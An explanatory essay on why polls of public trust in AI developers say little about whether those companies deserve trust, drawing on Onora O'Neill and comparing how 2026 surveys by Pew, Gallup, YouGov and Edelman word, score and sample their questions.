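# Measuring whether AI developers deserve trust rather than whether they receive it

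## Trust and trustworthiness as two different things to measure

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are the companies that train and release advanced AI models. Outsiders can rarely see how thoroughly these companies test a model before release or how they handle users' conversations with it, so anyone who deals with them has to rely heavily on trust. Pollsters ask the public how much it trusts these companies, and news outlets report the results.

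Trust is an attitude towards someone, or a decision to rely on them to do something in the expectation that they will do it. Trustworthiness is the other party's actual honesty, competence and reliability, whatever anyone thinks of them. A company can therefore be trusted more or less than it deserves. Pollsters measure people's attitudes towards the company, but to assess its trustworthiness, an investigator has to look at what it discloses, whether it keeps its promises, and what outside examiners, staff and incidents reveal.

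Methods for judging trustworthiness are immature. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two academic conferences on AI and ethics, concluded that researchers still do not know how to evaluate actual trustworthiness with concrete measures, or how to align people's perceptions with it. The review covered AI systems, and companies are harder to assess in at least one way, because they make promises about their future conduct that nobody can test yet.

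### O'Neill's argument against aiming for more trust

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from that year's BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) challenged the belief that Britain was in a crisis of trust. She thought the main evidence, opinion polls, was weak. People who told pollsters they distrusted the police still called them when trouble came, and people who said they distrusted hospital consultants still wanted their operations and were annoyed by delays. The polls also could not show that police officers or doctors deserved less trust than before. It is hard to say whether misconduct has grown, because nobody knows how much goes undetected in any period, and people who keep saying they have lost trust add no evidence about those they distrust.

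In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argued that the sensible aim is well-placed trust, which means trusting those who deserve it and distrusting those who do not. People usually conclude from polls about trust that there should be more of it, which she called a "stupid aim". The investors who handed their savings to Bernard Madoff, the American financier who defrauded them, had plenty of trust and would have been better off with less. She also objected to talk of "rebuilding" trust, because trust is given by other people and an institution cannot build it for itself. An institution can, however, be trustworthy and offer evidence that people can use. Her example was a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. By making itself vulnerable to its customers, the shop gives them good reason to believe what it tells them.

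King's College London's *Measuring trust in social surveys*, a briefing on survey methods, reports how she extended her argument in 2018. People want to place trust where an institution's claims, commitments and competence warrant it, but they seldom have detailed evidence and mostly rely on reputation and mental shortcuts. A survey of their attitudes therefore reflects the institution's reputation as well as whatever they know about it. Such data are useful to an advertiser or political campaign trying to shift opinion, but of little help to someone deciding whether to rely on the institution.

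Part of the trouble lies in the questions pollsters ask. O'Neill pointed out that a sensible person who hears "Do you trust greengrocers?" will want to reply "To do what?" She might trust a particular schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but never to drive the school minibus. Philosophers treat trust as a three-part relation, which the political theorist Russell Hardin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, puts as "A trusts B to do X". Whether someone trusts an AI developer depends heavily on X. A customer may trust a company to supply software that summarises a document accurately but not to keep the document private. Another may trust it with private documents but not to announce that its newest model has failed a safety test. Each of these tasks calls for its own evidence. Yet survey questions often leave X out, according to King's College London, so people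 who answer them have to average over tasks as well as over companies.

### What trustworthiness consists of

O'Neill said to look for competence in the relevant matter, honesty, and reliability. A person can lack any one of these while having the other two. She had some friends who were competent and honest, but she would not give them a letter to post because they were forgetful.

In management research, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) defines trust as a truster's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Three qualities in the other party encourage trust. Ability is skill within a specific domain, benevolence is a wish to do good to the truster apart from any profit motive, and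 integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable.

Ability, in Mayer and colleagues' model, is nearly the same as O'Neill's competence. Integrity covers most of what O'Neill meant by honesty and reliability, since Mayer and colleagues judged it partly by consistent past conduct and by whether words matched actions. But integrity also requires acceptable principles. A company that openly put profit above everything else, and always did what it announced, might count as honest and reliable but would still lack integrity in this sense. Benevolence has no counterpart on O'Neill's list. Mayer and colleagues had in mind relationships like the one between a mentor and a protégé, and it is hard to say what personal goodwill would mean for a company with millions of customers it has never met.

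Hardin's account of trust does not require goodwill. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes his description of trust as "encapsulated interest": I trust you because you value our continuing relationship, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a counterexample. An employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves their interests enough to keep the relationship going, but ignores one he can neglect without their knowing. Hardin's account counts him as trustworthy, though the women would disagree if they knew about the daydreaming. An AI developer that depends on subscriptions could behave similarly. It has good reason to serve the interests its customers can see, such as a product that works. It has less reason to pay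 for safety tests whose absence no customer would notice, and even less to consider people who will never be customers.

The qualities on O'Neill's list, honesty, competence and reliability, are easier to measure than motives, which are hard to observe from outside. An investigator can compare a company's statements with the facts, its work with the results, and its promises with what it later did. Reliability here has to mean more than predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, as Mayer and colleagues observed, but nobody will risk bringing him any. The list also doesn't cover whether the task a company is trusted to do is worth doing, since a company could be honest, competent and reliable in carrying out a harmful plan.

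Mayer and colleagues wanted to explain why one person comes to trust another, so their model uses *perceived* ability, benevolence and integrity. A pollster who replaces one question about trust with three about these components learns more about respondents' opinions but nothing about the company itself. The extra questions may add little even about opinion, because King's College London found that respondents hardly distinguish between the components.

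### Two publics with the same score

Suppose an industry has four companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, and only Alder and Birch are trustworthy. People in Northland trust only Alder and Birch, while people in Southland trust only Cedar and Dogwood.

| Company | In fact | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Trustworthy | Trusts | Distrusts |
| Birch | Trustworthy | Trusts | Distrusts |
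| Cedar | Untrustworthy | Distrusts | Trusts |
| Dogwood | Untrustworthy | Distrusts | Trusts |
| **Average trust in the poll** | | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Correct judgements** | | **4 of 4** | **0 of 4** |

A pollster who asks about all four companies and averages the answers will report 50% trust in both countries. If the figure then rises to 75% in each, the rise in Northland can only come from people starting to trust Cedar or Dogwood, which is a mistake, while the rise in Southland comes from people starting to trust Alder or Birch, which is an improvement. A company or government whose target was to raise trust would count both as successes.

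Publishing a separate figure for each company would help by showing that the two publics disagree, but it would not show which of them is right. That depends on the column headed "In fact", which interviews with the public cannot fill in.

Political scientists studying trust in government have used the same combinations. *In Praise of Skepticism* (Norris, 2022) proposes four categories, based on whether people trust a political system and whether it is trustworthy. In The Political Quarterly, "skeptical trust" means correctly judging that a political system is trustworthy, and "skeptical mistrust" means correctly judging that it is not.

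A measure is valid to the degree that it captures what people say it measures. The poll can be a valid measure of how Southlanders feel about AI companies, but it lacks validity when someone reads the 50% as a measure of whether those companies deserve trust. King's College London distinguishes construct validity, which is how well an instrument measures the underlying concept, from content validity, which is whether it covers all the relevant aspects of that concept.

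Trust and trustworthiness both apply to a score in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which measures trust in the AI industry by averaging three answers. One question asked how much people trust AI companies, on a scale from 1 to 7. The other two asked whether they trust the creators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to put safety over profits, and whether they trust an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. Their answers were scored as 1 for "no", 4 for "not sure" and 7 for "yes".

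Three questions cover more of the concept than one, which improves content validity, but averaging the answers loses some of that gain. Someone who picks the midpoint on one question, believes that the creators put safety first, and doubts that they can control what they build scores 4. So does someone who thinks the creators are capable but greedy, or someone who is unsure about both. Because all three questions measure beliefs, an investigator would need other evidence to find out whether the creators do put safety first.

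### How much a sign of trustworthiness is worth

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so investigators work from indicators, which are observable signs of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hardin described rational trust in much this way, as a process in which a person roughly estimates whether someone will prove trustworthy and corrects the estimate as evidence comes in. The size of the correction should depend on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of trustworthy companies that show a sign divided by the share of untrustworthy companies that show it. When the sign appears, multiplying the previous odds that a company is trustworthy by this ratio gives the new odds.

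In an invented example, 100 companies are trustworthy and 100 are not, so a company picked at random has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. If 90 of the trustworthy companies and 75 of the untrustworthy ones publish a statement of safety principles, a company with a statement has about a 55% chance of being trustworthy (90 of 165). If 60 of the trustworthy companies and 10 of the untrustworthy ones let outside inspectors publish whatever they find, a company that allows this has about an 86% chance of being trustworthy (60 of 70).

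| Sign (invented figures) | Trustworthy companies that show it | Untrustworthy companies that show it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being trustworthy with the sign | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% | 29% |
| Open inspection | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% | 31% |

Trustworthy companies are more likely to have a statement of principles than to allow open inspection. Still, having a statement barely changes the odds that a company is trustworthy, because most untrustworthy companies have one too. If a company has no statement, the probability that it is trustworthy drops to about 29%, slightly lower than if it refuses open inspection, because so few trustworthy companies go without a statement.

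The starting odds also matter. Someone who believes that only one company in ten is trustworthy starts at odds of 1 to 9, and open inspection raises these to 6 to 9, a 40% chance. Ten weak signs with a ratio of 1.2 each could together raise the odds about as much as one sign with a ratio of 6, but only if they were independent of one another, which ten documents from the same communications department are not.

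No list of real companies records their true trustworthiness, so nobody can calculate these ratios for AI developers. An analyst can still ask how easily an untrustworthy company could produce the same sign. Rosenstock (2023) argued in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot on their own signal ethical intent. Costly signals are better evidence because an untrustworthy company would find them too expensive to imitate.

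Public trust could be a sign of trustworthiness if people tended to know which companies deserved it. In *Facebook's Trust Rankings Can't Be Trusted*, a 2018 essay on the secret reputation scores Facebook gave its users, O'Neill accepted that reputation is sometimes a reasonable guide. It works for standardised goods and services, such as hotel chains, when the ratings come from a representative range of people and reflect their experience of the product, not merely their attitudes. Chatbot users have experience of how good the answers are, but hardly any have experience of how a company tests its models for danger, so their ratings of its testing mostly reflect its reputation.

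Likelihood ratios can also fall when people start to game a measure. O'Neill complained in 2002 that the targets and league tables of British public life gave people perverse incentives. Schools, for example, have reason to choose an exam board that sets easier papers, even if its syllabus is worse. To return to the invented figures, suppose customers start to favour companies with open inspection, and untrustworthy companies respond by finding compliant inspectors, until half of them can claim open inspection instead of a tenth. The ratio then falls from 6 to 1.2, and open inspection becomes no better as evidence than a statement of principles. Scorecards and audits, like polls, are therefore useful only to the extent that an untrustworthy company would have scored differently.

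### Whether institutions need trust regardless

The best objection to O'Neill is that trust has a value of its own, because institutions need public consent to work. *Trust in Justice* (2016) makes this case for police and courts, which depend on citizens to provide information and to serve as witnesses and jurors. O'Neill herself said that every profession and every institution needs trust. *Does political trust matter?* (Devine, 2023), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found a robust link between people's trust and both their political demands and how they deal with political institutions. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 67 studies and found small to moderate correlations between political trust and outcomes such as compliance with public policy and vaccination. Distrust of officials does harm when it leads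 people to refuse a good vaccine that those officials recommend.

But the example depends on the vaccine being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the benefits that philosophers attribute to trust, such as cooperation, knowledge and strong economies, and finds that they tend to come with justified trust. Cooperating benefits us only if the other side cooperates too. Believing what others say gives us knowledge only if they are not deceiving us. A witness who confides in a corrupt police force helps the force and may come to harm. Distrust is also valuable where the danger is real, for instance in protecting political minorities from tyranny.

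The correlations do not undermine this reply. Devine noted that the research relies heavily on cross-sectional designs, which measure trust and behaviour at a single point in time and so cannot easily separate the effects of trust from the effects of the good conduct that may have earned it. The objection does show that a low score can be a loss, so pollsters are measuring something that matters. But whether a particular low score is a loss or a sensible precaution depends on the institution.

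What philosophers call therapeutic trust seems to come before the evidence that it is deserved. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the family car, even though they suspect he may misuse it, because they hope their trust will make him more responsible. If this worked on companies, the public could make them more trustworthy by trusting them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the condition that the therapy would normally have to work. Parents find out whether it did by checking how the teenager treated the car.

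## What opinion polls ask about AI companies and how answers become headline figures

A journalist could report that 8%, 27%, 33% or 47% of Americans trusted AI or the companies behind it, depending on which 2026 survey they picked. These figures do not contradict one another, because the pollsters asked about different parties, named different tasks or none, and counted different answers as trust. The pollsters also recruited respondents in different ways, and several of them sell services to the kind of company they ask about.

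### From the technology to the people who run the companies

Some questions are about the technology itself. In a February 2026 poll with The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount, while 58% trusted it not much or not at all. It is hard to know what these people had in mind. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults that same month for the first type of AI they thought of, and 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Only 1% mentioned technology companies, though the question asked for a type of AI, not its makers.

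Trust in the technology also depends on what people want it to do. In a survey that ended on 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked how much people trusted AI to do four things. The share who trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" was 47% for providing accurate information, 38% for creating original ideas, 32% for making unbiased decisions and 23% for making ethical ones. This 24-point range among the same people suggests that O'Neill's question, "To do what?", matters to respondents too.

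Gallup and Bentley University ask about businesses that use AI. The question in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) is "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Respondents can answer "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% answered "a lot" or "some" in May 2026, down from 31% a year before. The share fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. Gallup (2025) reported that the 31% figure was 10 points higher than in 2023.

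The businesses in this question include banks, shops and employers, few of which have trained an AI model. Respondents may also have concerns other than responsible use in mind. Marco Marabelli, a Bentley professor, attributed young people's distrust to their fear that companies will use AI instead of hiring them, and to the electricity and water that data centres need. Some of the distrust is of business in general, since Gallup (2026) found in the same survey that only 41% trusted businesses to act in society's best interest.

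Pew's February survey asked how much confidence respondents had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Two per cent had a great deal of confidence, 6% quite a bit, 25% some, 38% not too much and 21% none, while 6% were not sure. The share giving each answer had changed by no more than two points since August 2024. The question covers both companies that make AI and companies that use it, so a respondent who thinks OpenAI is careless but her own bank is careful cannot give separate answers.

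In November Pew asked about leaders instead of companies. Ludwig (2026), in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, reported that 33% of US adults were confident that these leaders would act in the public's best interests. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com, in *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), reported that 4% had a great deal of confidence, 29% a fair amount, 45% little and 22% none. The share expressing confidence was 75% for the military, 38% for business leaders and 32% for elected officials. Tech leaders and elected officials are better described as level at the bottom, although Ludwig wrote that tech leaders scored lower than the other groups. "Tech company leaders" is also a wide category that includes people who run social networks and phone makers, and anger at either will lower the figure.

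On 13 November 2026, YouGov asked more directly about AI developers: "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (YouGov, 2026). The question covers the right people, but hardly any respondents have met or dealt with them, and "in general" doesn't specify what the leaders would be trusted to do.

British polling has mixed trust with liking. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reported that most Britons had negative opinions of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five were not fans. Someone can dislike a company for what it does to jobs and still expect it to keep their data safe, although dislike and distrust often go together.

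The Edelman Trust Barometer has the widest reach of these surveys. Edelman, a public relations firm, runs it every year, and surveyed people online in 28 countries for the 2026 edition. For various groups of people, it asks respondents "how much you trust that group of people to do what is right" (*Trust Amid Insularity*, 2026). On average across the countries, 76% trusted scientists, 54% trusted chief executives and 49% trusted government leaders. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide in the same year's industry results, and notes a large gap between China and the United States. Because "what is right" does not name a specific task, one respondent may take it to mean protecting children and another to mean beating foreign competitors, and Edelman counts their answers together.

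### Questions that name a task

A few polls have specified what people might trust AI developers to do. One was the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the source of the industry trust score in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. Answers to the survey's item about putting safety over profits ran from 1 ("no") to 7 ("yes"), with "not sure" in the middle. The mean was 3.19, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the mean, was 2.40.

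A mean of 3.19 is hard to interpret, but a reader can work back from it to the answers. Let *y* be the share who said yes and *n* the share who said no.

- Each "yes" lies 3 above the midpoint of 4 and each "no" lies 3 below it, so the mean is 4 + 3(*y* − *n*). Setting this equal to 3.19 gives *y* − *n* = −0.27.
- The squared distance from the midpoint is 9 for a "yes" or a "no" and 0 for "not sure", so it averages 9(*y* + *n*). It must also equal the squared standard deviation plus the squared gap between the mean and 4, or 5.76 + 0.66 = 6.42. That gives *y* + *n* = 0.71.

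Solving the two equations shows that about 49% of Americans polled in 2023 said developers did not put safety first, 22% said they did and 29% were not sure. These percentages are much clearer than 3.19 out of 7.

For the item on whether creators can control their AI, the paper's table gives a mean of 4.84, which would put "yes" 28 points ahead of "no". The 4.84 is probably a misprint, because an item about governments in the same table has the same mean and standard deviation, and the overall industry score of 3.34 is only possible if the control item averaged about 3.4. A mean of 3.4 would put "no" about 20 points ahead.

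Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) divided the question further, asking Americans whether they agreed that US AI companies are upfront about the risks of their products, respond quickly when those products cause harm, and keep improving them. These statements roughly correspond to honesty, reliability and competence. The industry got its highest ratings for usefulness, specifically for help with finding information and with scientific research.

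Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces an item from the polling company Ipsos on whether people trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. The item names a specific task, but again the companies use AI and don't necessarily develop it.

In a 2025 poll in Brazil, China, Germany, the UK and the US, Edelman asked how much people trusted various groups to tell them the truth about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Among junior employees, 39% trusted chief executives to do so, compared with 70% of executives, who were judging their own colleagues and in some cases themselves. A single percentage for all employees would depend heavily on the share of executives in the sample.

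Specific questions are clearer than general ones, and somebody could also check the opinions they collect. If people believe that AI companies are upfront about risks, a researcher can compare what the companies disclosed with what they knew. Nobody can do the same for a belief that the companies do what is right. Answers to specific questions are still opinions, though, and a respondent may say that developers put profits first merely because he assumes every company does.

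### Turning a scale into a percentage

Edelman's respondents answer on a nine-point scale. The firm then reports a top-box score, the percentage who chose 6 to 9. It labels percentages from 1 to 49 "distrust", 50 to 59 "neutral" and 60 to 100 "trust".

Suppose that ten people rate an AI company on this scale, and that some of them later change their minds.

| What changes | The ten ratings | Top-four score | Mean rating |
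|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 40% | 5.4 |
| Two people move from 5 to 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 60% | 5.6 |
| The people at 8 and 9 drop to 6 instead | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 40% | 4.9 |

If two out of ten respondents raise their ratings by one point each, the headline figure rises by 20 points and the company moves straight from "distrust" to "trust", although the mean rises by only 0.2. If the company's two keenest supporters instead give it much lower ratings, the mean falls by 0.5 and the headline figure does not change.

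In a real survey two people would make no difference, but a fifth of the sample moving from 5 to 6 would have the same effect. That boundary is awkward because 5 is the midpoint of the scale, and many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one, as Roser (2026) observed of surveys on AI in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Edelman counts everyone who chooses 5 as not trusting, so if every respondent did, the score would be 0%. The "distrust" label can also mislead in Edelman's actual results. Government leaders fall into that band with 49%, but the other 51% includes everyone who chose 5.

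Top-box scores have some advantages over means. Newspaper readers understand "54% trust chief executives" at once but learn little from a mean of 5.6. Taking a mean also assumes that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 8 to 9, and respondents may not use the scale that way. Pollsters can avoid choosing between the two by publishing the share who gave each answer, as Pew and YouGov do.

Surveys with fewer answer options also require a decision about which answers to count in the headline figure. In Pew's February survey, 8% of respondents had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Including those with "some" confidence raises the figure to 33%. This matches Pew's later November figure for tech leaders only by coincidence, because that figure came from a different question with different answer options.

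Headline writers can regroup the answers again. Fingerlakes1.com reported in a headline that one in three Americans were confident in tech leaders, and in the opening sentence that "just 4%" had a great deal of confidence. Both were accurate. YouGov similarly reported that only 5% of Americans in a December 2025 survey trusted AI a lot; 41% expressed distrust. Bentley University announced that 79% of young Americans "don't trust businesses to use AI". That figure combines "not much" and "not at all" answers, and the announcement omits the word "responsibly" from the question.

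### Who is in the sample

Pew and Gallup use probability samples, meaning they recruit people at random and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. As Roser explains, they send most invitations by post to randomly chosen addresses, and those who accept join a panel that answers surveys online. The pollsters then weight the results. For instance, if young men are 10% of the sample but 15% of the population, each young man's answers count one and a half times.

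YouGov surveys people from an opt-in panel of more than 30 million members worldwide. The panel's size lets it run polls quickly and cheaply, but nobody knows how the people who join differ from those who don't.

Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew put the same question to its probability panel and got 3%. Careless answering could explain a gap this large. Opt-in panels commonly reward members for each survey they finish, so some have a reason to click through without reading. If 3% of young people held the belief, and 17.5% of young respondents ticked "agree" to everything, the poll would report 20%. Weighting by age would not help, because these respondents would be in the correct age group.

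Random answers may distort the results of trust questions less. If the same 17.5% of respondents clicked at random among four answers, two of which counted as confidence, a true figure of 33% would come out as 36%. The smallest categories would be distorted more, with a true 4% who have "a great deal" of confidence coming out as nearly 8%. An opt-in poll can therefore show reasonably well whether confidence is closer to a third or two thirds, but it is a poor way to measure how many people hold a rare opinion.

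| Survey | Dates | Respondents | How the pollster found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew on tech leaders, reported by Ludwig | 16–23 November 2026 | 1,754 US adults | Random recruitment |
| Pew Research Center on US companies | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Random recruitment |
| Gallup with Bentley University | 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 US adults | Random recruitment |
| YouGov on four tasks | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | Opt-in panel |
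| AIMS, used in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* | May–July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | Commercial panels, matched to the census |
| Edelman | 25 October–16 November 2025 | 33,938 people in 28 countries | Online, matched on age, gender and region |

Pollsters use the phrase "nationally representative" for more than one kind of sample. The AIMS researchers apply it to a sample from commercial panels because they matched it to the census on age, education, race, gender, income and region. Matching on those six traits can't show that respondents resemble everyone else in their attitude to technology, and people who take online surveys as a pastime may well be more comfortable with technology than average.

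Edelman gives a margin of error of ±0.7 points for its global averages and between ±3.3 and ±3.7 for single countries. These are exactly the margins that the textbook formula gives for purely random samples of those sizes at Edelman's 99% confidence level. Pew's margin for its question on tech leaders is ±2.6 points at the usual 95% level, slightly wider than the formula's ±2.3 because Pew includes the extra uncertainty from weighting. Both margins cover only random sampling error. People who refuse Pew's invitation may differ from those who accept, and no formula can calculate by how much.

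Margins of error help in judging small changes. With samples of just over 3,000 people, two Gallup surveys would differ by more than about 2 points by chance only one time in twenty. Allowing for weighting, that threshold is perhaps 3 points. The fall from 31% to 27% in trust in businesses to use AI responsibly is therefore probably real. The one-point difference between tech leaders and elected officials in Pew's survey could easily be due to chance.

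### Who pays and what they sell

Pew is a nonprofit funded mostly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American charity. The Sentience Institute, a small nonprofit interested in the moral status of AI, runs the AIMS survey. The other pollsters have business customers.

Bentley University specialises in business education, and it says its survey with Gallup can help executives who want to "regain consumers' trust". Gallup advises companies on managing their staff and customers. YouGov sells daily tracking of brands against their competitors and research for public relations and crisis management. The free results on its website also advertise its panel. Morning Consult sells data on brands and public opinion.

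Edelman has the most direct interest, because companies pay it to improve their reputations. Its chief executive, Richard Edelman (2025), argued in *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom* that the industry lacked trust, and the firm gains when clients believe this. Its 2026 report for chief executives contains a good deal of advice on communication. The firm found that Americans of all parties trust people like themselves to tell the truth about AI, so it recommends that companies "speak through peer voices". A page on storytelling by executives includes the finding that 70% of people consider it important to learn about a chief executive's personal values before trusting them.

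None of this suggests that Edelman alters its numbers, and a survey in its 26th year is useful for studying how opinion changes. A sponsor has more influence over which questions the survey includes and what readers conclude from a low score than over the results. Edelman treats low trust as a problem that better communication can solve. A company that sold safety inspections might respond to the same score by recommending an inspection. Following Edelman's advice could raise a company's score without making it more honest or competent, which is the outcome O'Neill warned about.

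People also keep repeating headline figures after the surveys behind them are out of date. For example, they still repost an Edelman finding that US trust in AI companies fell from 50% to 35%. It appears to date from early 2024, when Fudzilla (2024) covered the firm's results on AI, so it is no guide to current opinion. The difference between that 35% and Gallup's 27% for 2026 isn't evidence of a decline either, because the two firms measured different things. Edelman asked about AI companies and counted answers in the top four points of a nine-point scale, while Gallup asked about any business that uses AI and counted two of four possible answers.

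## How question wording changes the answers

In November 2026 Roser compared five surveys of American adults to see whether different questions led to different conclusions about AI. He chose only surveys with random recruitment, which avoids the worst problems of opt-in panels. In all five, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one, but the size of each group depended heavily on the question.

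In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. In May, Gallup (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, 9% thought it did more good than harm, and 52% thought it did equal amounts of each. When Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults in March, 55% expected more harm, 34% expected more good, and only 11% chose neither.

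Gallup offered a middle answer and Quinnipiac didn't, but their questions are otherwise similar enough to estimate how people in the middle would answer if they had to choose. The share who see more harm is 16 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll than in Gallup's, and the share who see more good is 25 points higher. People who take the middle answer therefore seem to lean positive, by about three to two. Offering a middle answer shrinks the optimistic share more than the pessimistic share, so the public looks more one-sidedly pessimistic. The estimate is rough because the polls were two months apart and Gallup used a web form instead of telephone interviewers.

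Two polls outside Roser's selection came out differently. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports that 35% of 1,000 respondents agreed with a statement that the benefits are greater, while 37% disagreed. In July the polling firm HarrisX found that 56% of registered voters had a favourable view of AI, as Barrab reported in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (2026). The table also includes an early 2026 result from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*; a later wave of the same survey was one of Roser's five. The last column leaves out respondents who took neither side.

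| Pollster | What respondents judged | Negative | Positive | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Whether they feel concerned or excited | 52% | 9% | 85% |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 9% | 81% |
| Annenberg | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 42% | 17% | 71% |
| Quinnipiac | Whether AI will do more harm or good | 55% | 34% | 62% |
| Verasight | "The benefits of AI outweigh the risks" | 37% | 35% | 51% |
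| HarrisX | Whether they view AI favourably | 36% | 56% | 39% |

Part of the difference between the results comes from what the pollsters asked people to judge. Someone can like AI and still feel more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. The question format matters too, since some respondents agree with whatever statement they read, and Verasight's statement was positive. But the pollsters also interviewed different people in different months, and HarrisX left out adults who are not registered to vote, so the polls don't show how much of the gap between 85% and 39% is due to wording. Roser's comparison is good evidence that American adults with a negative view outnumber those with a positive one, but it doesn't show by how much.

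A question can also steer people towards an answer. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Roser took this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But asking how concerned people are suggests that there is something to be concerned about, and a respondent can accept that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival while thinking it very unlikely.

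None of these questions mentions AI developers. An illustrator may fear that AI will end her career and still believe what OpenAI says about its products, while someone excited about AI may think the company is reckless.

### Experiments that change a few words

Only an experiment can isolate the effect of wording. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a question, so that the groups differ only by chance and in what they read.

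Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, adapted questions from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their confidence in institutions since the 1970s. They collected 18,758 answers online between July 2020 and April 2021, asking one question per survey. Some people rated how much they trusted those in charge of American companies "to do what is best for society", on a scale from 1 to 7. Others rated those in charge of American companies "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". The researchers did the same for police precincts, hospitals and government agencies.

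| Institution | Mean trust, AI not mentioned | Mean trust, AI mentioned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.8 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.4 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.4 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.2 |

Collins and Jones treated 4, the midpoint of the scale, as the border between trust and distrust. Adding five words to the question moved the police's rating from one side of the midpoint to the other.

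Some wordings that didn't mention AI also lowered trust in companies. Mean trust was 3.29 for companies that use implicit bias training, which teaches staff about unconscious prejudices, and 3.53 for companies that use smartphone apps. Mentioning mindfulness training made no reliable difference, so a longer question doesn't by itself lower trust. The extra words may have changed which companies people had in mind. Someone who reads "American companies" might think of a carmaker or a local builder, while someone who reads about AI might think of Facebook. If so, part of the 0.4-point drop for AI reflects a difference between the two sets of companies rather than a penalty for using AI.

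The experiment concerns organisations that use AI, so it is indirect evidence about AI developers. Collins and Jones also wrote questions about research labs that develop AI, but their published analysis covers only the four institutions in the table.

Critics of the AI industry worry that people will trust a system too much if its makers say it "knows" or "decides". Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this on 954 people with eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two sources of legal advice. Participants read a human-like description of one product in each pair, picked at random, and a plain description of the other. When asked which they would trust for their own use, they picked the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%. Chance alone could easily produce that one-point difference from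 50%, but with so many choices it would be unlikely to hide a large effect.

The effect varied by product. For recommendation systems and personal assistants, participants chose the human-like description about 56% of the time. The design also does not measure how much people trusted either product. Some participants said they distrusted both and picked the one that would do less damage if it failed, for instance because it dealt with hobbies rather than money.

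Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about AI, in either human-like or plain language, and asked for their views before and after reading. They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the evidence, here that the language had an effect and that it had none. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

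Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. They came to see its effect on society as much less positive, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, although some of that shift may be because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after. They held developers about as responsible for harm as they had before.

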